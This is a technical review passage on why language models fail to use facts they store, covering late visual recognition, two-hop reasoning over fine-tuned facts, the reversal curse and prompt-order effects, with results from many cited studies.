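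### Whether visual training damaged the facts

Visual training may have altered or erased facts that the original text model stored. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Mistral lost accuracy on most language tests after such training. The largest losses were on mathematics and science questions, which depend heavily on reasoning, so those losses are weaker evidence that stored facts changed.

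Venhoff and colleagues compared each LLaVA model with its original text model, so their main comparison can't rule out that training damaged the model's stored facts. Their 35 percent repair rate doesn't rule this out either, because inserting MLP outputs from the original model could make up for a late lookup but could equally replace damaged facts.

Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same vision-language model both the name and the picture. Counting only entities it could identify, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 45.3 percent of questions correctly with names and 27.6 percent with pictures. A 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model scored 65.6 and 53.4 percent. Damage to the stored facts could lower accuracy with both names and pictures, but it can't explain the gaps between them, because the weights are the same in both cases. When asked for a person's spouse or parent, the models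 often answered with the pictured person's own name, as one might expect if they had identified the person but not retrieved the relative's name.

Image representations can also take until the later layers to resemble text representations when the language model's weights are unchanged. In an earlier experiment, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues trained only the adapter and left Gemma 2 2B as it was (*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025). The image representations matched the model's text features only from around layer 18 of 26. The experiment didn't test factual recall.

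### Letting the model write before answering

If the model recognizes what a picture shows too late to recall facts about it, writing out the name before answering should help. But reasoning can also improve answers to text questions, so a test should compare the gain on picture questions with the gain when the question gives the name in text.

Eleven of the 14 models gained more with pictures than with names. Pixtral Large gained 15 points with pictures and 4 with names, reducing its gap from 12 points to 1. LLaVA-1.5 13B gained 9 points with pictures and 1 with names, halving its gap. But LLaVA-MORE, which had the largest gap, gained 5 points either way, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B gained 3. LLaVA-1.5 7B lost a point with pictures, while its text model gained 5. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this loss to less structured responses.

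The gains also don't follow the supposed delay very closely. Qwen2.5-VL 7B had almost no gap and early information about the object, yet it gained 15 points with pictures and 5 with names. Gemma 3 12B gained 6 points with pictures and 1 with names. Something other than late recognition must have contributed to these gains. The prompts also differed. With pictures, models had to describe the image, identify its subject and write three to four sentences, while with names they wrote two to three sentences about the subject.

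### Tests on newer models

Several studies from 2026 confirm that models can recognize a picture and still fail to use what they know about it, but they also show how many errors have other causes. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Qwen3-VL 8B. For 13 to 21 percent of questions, the model recognized the subject but answered correctly only when the question named it. For 37 to 64 percent, it recognized the subject but answered wrongly even when given the name. The recognition test asked the model to accept the right name and reject three wrong ones, which is easier than naming the subject, so some apparent recall failures may be failures of recognition.

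The difference between photographs and names was smaller for Qwen3.5 27B in *GraphSeer* (2026). On two sets of 500 questions, it answered 6 and 11 percent correctly from photographs, compared with 8 and 14 percent when the question named the subject. It could name the subject of only 35 and 47 percent of the photographs, so the photograph scores reflect failures to recognize the subject as well as failures to recall the fact. The low scores with names suggest that the model lacked many of the facts or had trouble recalling them.

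Late recognition can also make a model favor the wrong source of information. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models false statements, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, and then asked about the subject by name or picture. They kept only cases where the model could identify the subject and could recall the true fact when not given the false statement. When asked for a building's country, Gemma 3 12B gave the stored answer 2 percent of the time when the building was named and 83 percent of the time when it was shown in a picture.

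Paraselli and colleagues found that when a subject is named, early attention to the false statement suppresses the lookup of the stored fact. They argue that when the subject is shown in a picture, the model recognizes it too late for this suppression. Copying image states from the later layers into the first layer lowered the rate of stored answers to near the rate with names. But this rate would also fall if the copied states disrupted the lookup, so the test needs a control with unrelated states. Written reasoning did not reliably close the gap between names and pictures, which remained at 27 points in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 31 in Ministral 3 8B. Gemma 3 27B showed little gap even without written reasoning.

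The account of slow recognition seems to conflict with the early probe results for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. This may be because the probes distinguished 50 broad kinds of object, whereas these questions required identifying a particular person, building or artwork. A model could recognize a tower early but take longer to identify it as the Eiffel Tower.

For models that think before answering, misidentifying the subject of the picture is now the larger problem. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, including Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 12B, in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*. On average, 76.3 percent of the models' errors came from misidentifying the subject, and supplying its name corrected 84.9 percent of these. Venhoff and colleagues would have excluded cases of misidentification.

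Many of these misidentifications may be access failures. Min and colleagues took questions for which a model identified the subject correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, and added a distinctive visual detail to the reasoning of a failed attempt. For a painting of two apostles, the detail might be Saint Peter's keys. Compared with adding nothing, this raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while adding a general description raised it by 2.1. The hints were strong, because the researchers selected details from which another model could name the subject without seeing the image. Even so, the models had already identified the same pictures in other attempts, which suggests that they failed because they didn't find the right cue, not because they recognized the subject too late.

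## New facts that a model can state but not use

Developers can add facts to a finished model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples). The model then usually answers direct questions about the new facts correctly, but it often fails when it has to answer a two-hop question immediately and one of the new facts is the first step. The first version of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, from 2024, called this failure the two-hop curse.

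### Combining two invented facts

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 693 pairs of linked facts about invented people. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written reasoning, so the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the two separate facts, each in 30 wordings. The researchers then tested the models on the two-hop questions about these 243 pairs.

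With invented facts, a model can't use the shortcuts that complicate questions about real people. Nothing in its original training connects Russ with Showing, and the two facts never appear in the same document in the fine-tuning data for the test pairs. If a model does better than chance, it must have combined the two facts.

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the right answers about the same probability as answers shuffled at random between questions.

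Storing the facts in the wrong order across layers can't be the whole explanation. If facts ended up in random layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so models should get roughly half of the questions right. Even when the researchers trained Llama's first 12 layers on the first facts and the next 12 on the second facts, its immediate answers stayed at chance.

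The models did better in easier settings. Llama could combine some pairs of invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. For example, after learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes say who created that language. Across 17 small sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the natural ones, and it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions immediately.

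Part of that 20 percent is probably guessing. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reran this test with 18 sets of facts and also tested the models before fine-tuning. Llama's score rose from 8 percent before fine-tuning to 17 percent after it, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 9 to 11 percent. Llama can therefore use a new fact in this way, but only weakly.

### What the second step finds at the bridge

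Most of the experiments in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* use MQuAKE edits, which replace a true fact with a false one. One edit makes Iwakura Tomomi, a 19th-century Japanese statesman, a citizen of New Zealand. The model must then name his country's head of government. New Zealand is the bridge entity, and the model can already name its head of government.

Qwen2.5 7B answered 30 percent of 213 such questions correctly after plain fine-tuning, down from 54 percent of the corresponding questions with its original facts. Missing knowledge can't account for the drop, since the fine-tuned models recalled 97 to 100 percent of the new facts and the original models knew 86 to 91 percent of the second facts.

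The paper's explanation relies on what it calls a reading window, the range of layers in which the second step reads the bridge. In the insertion experiments on natural facts, supplying the bridge at early to middle layers restored much of the second step, but supplying it late did not. To find where the window ends, another experiment blocked all attention to the bridge from a given layer onward. The earliest layer at which blocking could start while the model kept at least 90 percent of its right answers was layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 26 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

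These endpoints are approximate. Even blocking from the early layers removed only 40 to 48 percent of the right answers, so more than half did not depend on later reading of that position. Losing 10 percent of all the right answers could therefore mean losing a fifth or more of those that depended on it.

For each question, the paper then compared the hidden state at the bridge with the original model's state on reading the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning slightly increased the median distance between the two, from 0.70 to 0.79. The bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 38 percent of questions after fine-tuning, so most bridges still resembled the old entity more. The measure is noisy, because 23 percent were already closer to the new entity before the model had learned the new facts.

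Replacing that one state with the original model's state for the new entity, at a layer inside the window, raised accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B from between 21 and 28 percent, depending on the training method, to 54 or 55 percent. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. This comparison shows that the improvement depended on the content of the inserted state. The original back-patching experiments lacked this kind of control.

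Fine-tuning must have done some damage beyond the bridge, because the same replacement gave 68 percent in the model before fine-tuning. The paper's conclusion that the second step is intact and only the bridge is wrong is therefore slightly too strong.

### Training the bridge to match

The proposed remedy adds a loss term, a penalty that training tries to reduce, for a bridge that doesn't look like the new entity. For the Iwakura edit in Qwen2.5 7B, it works as follows:

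1. The model trains on the statement that Iwakura Tomomi is a citizen of New Zealand, along with six paraphrases. The ordinary loss for predicting the next token is L_LM.
2. The model processes a description such as "the country of citizenship of Iwakura Tomomi". Its hidden state at the last token, at layer 24, is h.
3. The original model processes "This is about New Zealand". Its hidden state at the end of the country's name, at the same layer, is e.
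4. The first new term measures how far apart the two states are: L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².
5. A second term, L_keep, measures how far the corresponding states for three other people have moved from where they were in the original model, so that the edit doesn't change everyone's citizenship.

Training then minimizes the total:

L = L_LM + 3 (L_read + L_keep)

The test prompt was "The head of government of the country where Iwakura Tomomi holds citizenship is". After plain fine-tuning, the model continued with "also a citizen of New Zealand". After training with the new terms, it answered Jacinda Ardern, the benchmark's answer.

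Across all 213 questions, the median distance at layer 24 fell to 0.16 and accuracy rose to 71 percent. Exact wording mattered little, since accuracy was 69 percent on questions that contained none of the descriptions used in training.

The 71 percent is also higher than the 54 percent the model scored with its own facts, but those questions had different bridge entities, which may have been harder. A follow-up removed this difference by retraining the model on its own true facts. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 54 to 67 percent with the new terms and fell to 46 percent with plain fine-tuning. Some of the model's own facts may therefore have the same problem at the bridge as newly taught ones.

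With this method, the model kept only 66 percent of the facts it had already learned about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 42 percent under plain fine-tuning.

### Whether models need practice instead

Others have argued that models fail because they never practice reasoning with the new fact. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) added practice tasks to the training data. For example, a model taught that someone is a citizen of Japan might be told that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then asked which page mentions that person's country. With these tasks, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 57.3 percent of one set of MQuAKE questions, compared with 27.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

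Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue that updating knowledge is a reasoning problem. They put each new fact in a short story and had the model write questions that use the fact as an intermediate step. They then trained the model to reproduce the answers that a copy of itself gave when shown the story, a method called self-distillation. After this training, Qwen3 32B answered 89.0 percent of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions immediately, compared with 36.0 percent when the training used only direct questions about each fact.

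*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* questions how much of this improvement comes from reasoning. In many MQuAKE questions, the new fact is the last step, so the answer is a phrase that the model has been trained to produce. A model given only plain fine-tuning answers 81 to 89 percent of these questions correctly. The table gives accuracy on the 213 questions where the new fact comes first and the model has to build on it.

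| Model | Own facts (%) | Plain fine-tuning (%) | CaKE practice tasks (%) | Self-distillation (%) | Bridge loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 30 | 27 | 34 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52 | 30 | 31 | 38 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 38 | 42 | not tested | 78 |

CaKE-style practice made almost no difference in the three smaller models, and self-distillation added 4 to 8 points. This experiment only partly tests Gao and colleagues' method, because it used much smaller models and only about five practice questions per fact. But their own result may overstate how well the model combines facts. One of their practice questions asks for the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling, who is its invented new chief executive. A model that has practiced this question can store the slogan as a fact about Sterling and answer without the second lookup,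 even if the test words the question differently.

Their comparison of immediate and reasoned answers shows that models can also make errors on edited facts by overriding them. On questions that combined two or three realistic updates, written reasoning raised accuracy from 71.9 to 99.0 percent. On MQuAKE's implausible edits, it lowered accuracy from 89.0 to 43.6 percent. In one case, the model recalled the edited fact, called it fictional and used the original fact instead. If the only problem were that the new facts became available too late in the computation, writing them out should have helped.

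### Too late, or in the wrong form

A model might be unable to use a new fact for any of three reasons. The bridge may come to represent New Zealand only after the reading window has closed, which would be a timing failure. It may represent New Zealand in time, but in a form that lets the model write the words "New Zealand" and not look up who governs the country. Or it may never represent New Zealand at all.

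The best evidence that lateness alone can make a fact unusable comes from an experiment without fine-tuning. In *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote facts, such as that object A is red and sweet, directly into models' hidden states. For each attribute word, they added a vector at positions reserved for that object. They counted a success only if the model answered four related questions correctly, two of them after the objects had swapped one attribute.

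In nine recent models, writing the facts at 20 percent of the model's depth succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time. At 65 percent of the depth, it succeeded at most 11.5 percent of the time, and at 80 percent it never succeeded. In four other models, Li and colleagues also inserted the states that the model itself forms when it reads the same facts. These insertions also failed at late layers, even though the states were in exactly the form the model uses there.

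The researchers then wrote the facts early but removed them from what attention could read in the lowest 65 percent of layers. Success fell to 6.2 percent or less, so later tokens must get the facts from those layers. The same pattern appeared in a task that required a stored fact. With "QUVO is at Meteora" written into its hidden states, a model had to say which object was in Greece. Four models succeeded in 24 to 64 percent of cases when the new fact was written early and in 0 to 19 percent when it was written at middle layers.

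These results establish a deadline, but they don't show that fine-tuned facts arrive too late. The measurements at the bridge suggest that fine-tuning often fails to put the new entity there at all. Throughout the reading window, the state stays about as far from the new entity as before fine-tuning, although in about half of those layers it is, on average, closer to the new entity than to the old one. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for producing "New Zealand" at the end of a sentence, but it doesn't require the phrase "the country where Iwakura Tomomi holds citizenship" to take on a new meaning. The failure may therefore be closer to a missing cue than to a delay.

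Some evidence suggests that the new fact arrives late at the end of the prompt. The models trained by plain fine-tuning or with CaKE's tasks answered with the new bridge entity in 25 to 56 percent of their errors, for instance naming a country when asked for its head of state. By the time the model gives that answer, it has no layers left to look anything up. But the model may just be giving the answer it was trained to give whenever that person's name appears.

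The evidence that plain fine-tuning leaves the new entity at the bridge in the wrong form is also indirect. When *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* trained the bridge toward the vector that makes a model output the entity's name, at the same layer and with the same weight, accuracy was only 22 to 23 percent. A bridge in that form would clearly fail, but plain fine-tuning sets no target at the bridge, so the experiment doesn't show that plain fine-tuning produces that form.

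Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, also conclude that the information fails to line up with the middle layers that need it, rather than emerging too late. They taught models biomedical and academic facts and then copied hidden states at the first entity's name from one layer to another. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy on two-hop biomedical questions from 12.4 to 50.4 percent, while copying states from an unrelated fact raised it only to 19.4 percent. They chose the layers by how well the copying worked, so 50.4 percent is an upper limit. Moving states from late layers to middle ones helped, as the timing account predicts, but so did moving states from early layers to middle ones.

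Training that pulled the middle-layer state at the name toward a later one nearly doubled two-hop accuracy in two Qwen models. The gain did not extend to the 213 MQuAKE questions, where Qwen2.5 7B trained this way scored 23 percent, lower than with plain fine-tuning.

Timing is a more plausible explanation when an editing method changes only certain layers. AlphaEdit, which writes new facts into early MLPs, reached 58 percent in Qwen2.5 7B when the edited fact was the first step and 9 percent when it was the second. Yao and colleagues found the same imbalance with ROME, which also edits early layers, and the opposite imbalance with WISE, which edits late layers. A delay would produce both patterns. If the bridge emerges above the edited layers, an early edit can't act on it, and a late edit supplies the bridge too late for the second step. The form of the edit may also contribute to the first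 pattern, because AlphaEdit ties each edit to the model's state when the prompt names the subject.

A similar mismatch might explain why models can't combine two invented facts at all. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small eight-layer transformers on facts made of arbitrary symbols. The models learned to combine two facts when the second had also served as the second step of other training questions, but never when they had learned it only on its own. The entity linking the two facts was available by layer 5, but for facts learned alone, the layers above had learned only to pass on an answer that the lower layers had already found. Training those upper layers to look up the same facts from hidden states substantially improved the results, even without examples that combined two facts.

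If larger models behave this way, Llama may have learned "Hay was born in Showing" in a form it can use only when "Hay" appears in the prompt. A natural fact would be easier to use as a second step because it appeared in many more contexts during training. Teaching the second facts to higher layers did not help, perhaps because those layers still learned them from prompts that contained the name. No one has tried the bridge loss on two invented facts. It would be harder to apply there because it copies the model's existing representation of the bridge entity, and the model has none for Hay.

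## Questions that reverse the order in which a fact was learned

A model can fail to use a newly taught fact even when a question needs no other fact. A model that has learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can often answer what Barrington directed, but not who directed "A Journey Through Time". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

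"The Reversal Curse" (Berglund et al., 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on short statements about invented celebrities. For 30 people the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each statement appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of 30 people appeared in both orders, so the models could learn that such statements are reversible.

When a question followed the order used in training, the largest model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time and the right description 50.0 percent of the time. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.1 percent or less. Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data, using three training runs at each of four model sizes. No run showed a significant difference, and in 11 of the 12 the right name was on average slightly less likely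 than the random one.

The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. After three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 did so at least 96 percent of the time.

Berglund and colleagues then tested facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79 percent of the time. When they gave it the parents it had correctly named and asked for a child of each, it named the celebrity in at least one of ten attempts for only 33 percent of the pairs. For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. The comparison favors the first direction because it includes only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in that direction. GPT-4's training may also have taught it to withhold personal information, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

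### Why one direction leaves the other untrained

A very small model shows how this can happen. Suppose it has one adjustable score Θ(x, y) for each pair of tokens, which sets how likely y is to follow x:

p(y | x) = exp Θ(x, y) / Σ exp Θ(x, v), summed over every token v

One training step of size η on the sequence "x y" changes the scores as follows:

Θ(x, v) ← Θ(x, v) + η (1 − p(v | x)) if v = y, and Θ(x, v) − η p(v | x) otherwise

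The step changes only scores that start from x. The reverse question depends on Θ(y, x), which starts from y, so the step does not change it.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved a similar result for a model that represents tokens as fixed random vectors. If L is the training loss, L_rev is the loss on the reverse question and t is training time, then with high probability:

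L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

With long enough vectors, ε can be close to zero, which keeps the right-hand side near 1 even as the training loss becomes small. The model can therefore learn the forward fact almost perfectly while hardly improving on the reverse, even though the training data gave all the other pairs in both orders. Zhu and colleagues extended the analysis to one-layer transformers under some simplifying assumptions, and found the same asymmetry in experiments with deeper ones. They also used the analysis to explain why a model that learns A → B and B → C separately struggles to get from A to C without written reasoning, as in the two-hop curse.

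Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the problem to the order in which the training objective breaks up a text. The probability of two names appearing together can be written in two ways:

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b | a) = p(b) · p(a | b)

If a always comes first, next-token prediction trains only the first version. In principle, p(a | b) follows from what the model has learned:

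p(a | b) = p(a) · p(b | a) / Σ p(a′) · p(b | a′)

But the sum covers every person who might have directed the film, and nothing in next-token training makes the model search through all of them when it reads the film's title.

The best evidence that the training objective matters comes from changing it while keeping the model and the facts the same. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for two GLM models, which can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in a hidden stretch of text from the words on both sides. After next-token training on statements that gave a name and then a description, both models scored 0 percent when asked for the name from the description. After training on filling in gaps, they scored 88 and 74 percent. A similar method raised two Llama models from 0 to about 70 percent. Neither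 method solved the opposite case, where the training text gave the description first and the question asked for the description from the name.

Letting a model use context from both directions does not fully solve the problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* distinguishes whether a model's design allows the reverse prediction from whether the reverse question activates what training changed. An edit fitted to the forward question can fail on the reverse one even in a model that can fill in any part of a sentence.

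A third explanation is more closely related to timing. In the standard account of recall, the lower layers build up a representation of an entity the model reads, while a representation of an entity it is about to name emerges in the upper layers. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that the model fails to connect the two, so what it learns about the film when predicting its name does not carry over to when it reads the name.

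To test whether transformers could learn reversal without this obstacle, Wang and Sun removed the names and gave each entity a single learnable vector. The models trained on some pairs of entities in both orders and on others in only one order, which they then had to reverse. Ordinary transformers did well, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98 (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 is perfect). Next-token prediction therefore doesn't always prevent reversal. Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes fixed vectors, but Wang and Sun's vectors could change during training, which may explain the different result.

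Models with one layer did about as well as models with 18, so a shortage of layers did not cause the failure to reverse facts in this setting.

Names also cause a second problem, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. If two names activate many of the same neurons, a training step meant for one person also changes the representation of the other. Let a and b be the two representations, α and β the neuron activations that produce them, and L the loss. In a simplified layer, one step changes a by:

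Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

The second term is interference from b, and it grows with the overlap α · β. In a model that Wang and Sun designed to connect the two representations, reversal became less accurate as more entities shared a first or last name.

### Training in both directions

If training never created the reverse link, one remedy is to train it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once in normal order and once backward. The backward version keeps names intact, so "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Cruise". The model still reads from left to right, but it must now predict Cruise from Pfeiffer. Another version of the method cuts the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the segments.

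The table gives accuracy on reverse questions about invented celebrities for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

| Fine-tuning | Producing the name (%) | Producing the description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order only | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Also backward, names kept intact | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| Also backward, random segments | 99.0 | 70.0 |

Keeping only names in their original word order helps very little when the model has to produce a description, because it still trains on descriptions whose words are in the wrong order. The text a model can produce depends closely on the text it had to predict during training.

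A test with invented biographies shows the same dependence. After reverse training, small models could name nearly everyone when given all their other biographical details, but almost no one when given only a birth date. The name comes after all the other details in the backward text, so the models had learned to predict it from all of them together.

The method had a smaller effect on real facts. Golovneva and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch and asked them to name a celebrity when given the name of the celebrity's parent. With ten attempts per question, the best reverse-trained model answered 10.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 3.9 percent for a normal model trained with the same amount of computation.

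Such training could work by giving the model one representation of a fact that serves both directions, or by adding a second entry for the reverse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found more support for a second entry. They compared two training methods that hide part of a statement and make the model restore it. The first used models that can use the text on both sides of the gap. The second gave a left-to-right model the statement with a gap, followed by the complete statement. Both improved reversal on all four datasets, but the results varied widely. On the invented celebrities, the first method reached 86.4 percent and the second reached 45.0 percent.

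They then repeated the training without ever hiding the entity that the reverse question asks for. The models still had to restore other parts of the statement, but reverse accuracy fell to 0 percent on all three datasets where this test was possible. The models needed practice predicting the first entity from the second, and seeing both together was not enough.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's hidden states at the point where it answers. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and a linear probe could not reliably distinguish the difference between those two states from the difference between the fact's state and that of some other fact. This evidence is weaker than the training result. The two states have to produce different answers, so they could differ even if both drew on the same stored fact, and a linear probe can't detect a nonlinear connection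 between them.

However, models may sometimes learn reversal without training on the reversed facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding regularizing examples to the training data lets ordinary left-to-right models learn reversal, including a model with one layer. This agrees with Wang and Sun's finding that the standard design can learn the general rule under the right conditions.

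### Reverse questions about natural facts

Large models do much better on facts from ordinary text. Of the WikiProfile facts that GPT-5 encoded, it recalled 82.9 percent on direct questions, which follow the article's order, and 74 percent on reverse questions when it had to answer immediately. Calderon and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 models, all except Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse on reverse questions. The gap remained when the researchers included facts that the models did not encode and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

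One reason for the difference is that natural text states many facts in both orders. Training data may include an article on Love and Money that mentions Bobby Paterson and a text on Paterson that mentions the band. Golovneva and colleagues point out that this is less likely for rare facts, since a fact that appears only once appears in only one order. One order can also be more common when a fact links a well-known person to an obscure one. Many texts start with Tom Cruise and then mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few start with her. GPT-4's trouble with celebrities' parents may therefore come from how often each order appeared in its training data.

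The reverse questions in WikiProfile can also contain details that help a model answer them. For example, "There's Still Tomorrow" premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but other films did too, so the reverse question has to specify a film directed by Paola Cortellesi. A model could answer from the link between the director and the film without using the festival. The 74 percent figure therefore doesn't isolate the ability to recall facts in reverse.

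WikiProfile's encoding test does not show that a reverse link exists either, because its questions also follow the article's order. A model that had learned the fact only in that direction would pass the encoding test and fail the reverse questions, and WikiProfile would count this as a recall failure.

### Why recognizing the answer is weaker evidence

Calderon and colleagues argue that models have learned the reverse links, because they can recognize answers that they fail to produce. In multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers reason that if models had learned only one direction, reverse questions should be harder in any format.

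However, multiple choice gives the model another way to answer. If the question is which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, the model can start from the option "Love and Money", recall who formed that band, and check that the answer matches. This is the same recall that the direct question requires, so it needs no reverse link.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, showed that models can choose the right answer in multiple choice even when their training gave the fact in only one order. They fine-tuned six chat models on invented celebrities and asked for the name that went with a description. They scored open answers by how many words of the right answer each contained. Guessing would score 25 percent on the multiple-choice questions.

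| Order in the training text | Open answer (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9 | 65–78 |
| Description first | 85–94 | 22–31 |

Models trained on text that gave the name first could hardly ever produce the name, but they usually chose it correctly in multiple choice. The people were invented, so the facts can't have appeared in the other order elsewhere in the training data. Success in multiple choice is therefore compatible with having no reverse link.

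The result in the second row is stranger, because models trained on description-first statements could produce the name when asked directly but did no better than guessing when the same name was among four options. To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing. On questions that asked for a name, the fact began with a name 71 to 97 percent of the time. The models tended to start from the names in the options, and description-first training had not taught them to recall a description from a name. In one case, Llama 2 13B wrote that one of the wrong options, Xavier Pendleton, had composed the work in question.

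This also counts against the idea that the models choose the name that appeared with the description in training, because the two appeared together just as often in the description-first statements, where the models failed at multiple choice. That failure was clearly one of access, since the models had learned the fact and could produce it, but the options led them to look it up in the wrong direction.

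The same approach can improve answers to reverse questions. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) takes candidate children for a given parent and scores each by how well the model predicts the parent from the child. This gave more accurate answers than scoring the children from the parent or letting the model generate an answer in either direction.

### Whether more computation should help

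The extra computation from thinking may help a model retrieve a reverse link that it stored but has trouble recalling, but it should not help if the model never stored the link. On WikiProfile, thinking raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Thinking did not narrow the gap in Gemini 2.5 Flash or the Gemma 3 models.

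Calderon and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. That is plausible for facts that models have read in both orders, but thinking can also help a model that has no reverse link. The model can list several Scottish bands from the 1980s, recall the members of each, and stop when it reaches Bobby Paterson. The written names turn a reverse question into a series of direct ones, much as the options in a multiple-choice question do.

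Testing facts taught in only one order would help separate these explanations. If thinking also helped the model answer reverse questions about invented celebrities, the model would probably be searching through candidates, and its written reasoning should show wrong names before the right one. If thinking helped only with facts that the training data gave in both orders, it would be more likely that the model had stored the reverse link but the question was a poor cue for it.

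Timing is a poor explanation for the failures on invented facts. These questions need only one lookup, with no second step that has to use the name, so a name that emerged in a late layer could still affect the output. The correct name should then be at least somewhat more likely than a random one, but Berglund and colleagues found no sign of that. Models also need practice predicting the missing entity, which suggests that they encoded the forward fact but never formed the association needed to answer the reverse question.

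Wang and Sun's account involves layers, but the obstacle it describes is the form of the representation. The problem is similar when a bridge entity appears early enough for the second step but in a form that step can't use.

Failures on reverse questions about natural facts probably have several causes. Some links may be missing, and others may be weak because the training text rarely gave the fact in the reverse order. To estimate the share of each, researchers would need a model whose training data they can search. They could then compare its answers to reverse questions about facts stated in one order with its answers about facts stated in both.

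## How the order and wording of a prompt change the answer

In the reversal experiments, the order of words in the training text mattered. The order of a prompt can matter too, even when the prompt contains everything the model needs, because the causal mask makes the model process each part of the prompt without access to what follows.

### One question in two orders

Suppose a prompt contains this passage: "Mara had a ticket for the ferry, but a storm closed the harbor, so she went by train." The question is how Mara traveled, and the options are A (by ferry), B (by train), C (by bus) and D (by car). The passage can come before or after the question and options. The table shows which other parts of the prompt the model can use at each position.

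| Position | Passage first | Passage last |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | None | Question, all four options |
| Question | Passage | None |
| Option B | Passage, question, option A | Question, option A |
| Last position | Everything | Everything |

When the passage comes first, the hidden states at "by train" can reflect the fact that Mara took a train. When it comes last, those states would be the same if the passage said she took a bus. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, express this in terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If h is the options' hidden states, C the passage, Q the question and O the options, then with the passage last:

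h = f(Q, O), so I(h; C | Q, O) = 0

A wrong answer here resembles a timing failure, because the fact appears too late in the prompt to affect how the model processes the options. It isn't strictly an access failure, since the fact is in the prompt and not in the weights.

The model can still answer the question. Because the passage comes after the options, the model could match "went by train" to option B when it processes those words. Ok and Lee overlook this route when they argue that the model has to compare the options with the passage in a single step at the last position. The mask blocks one way of making the comparison, and only experiments can show how much models depend on that way.

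### Why models do worse with the passage last

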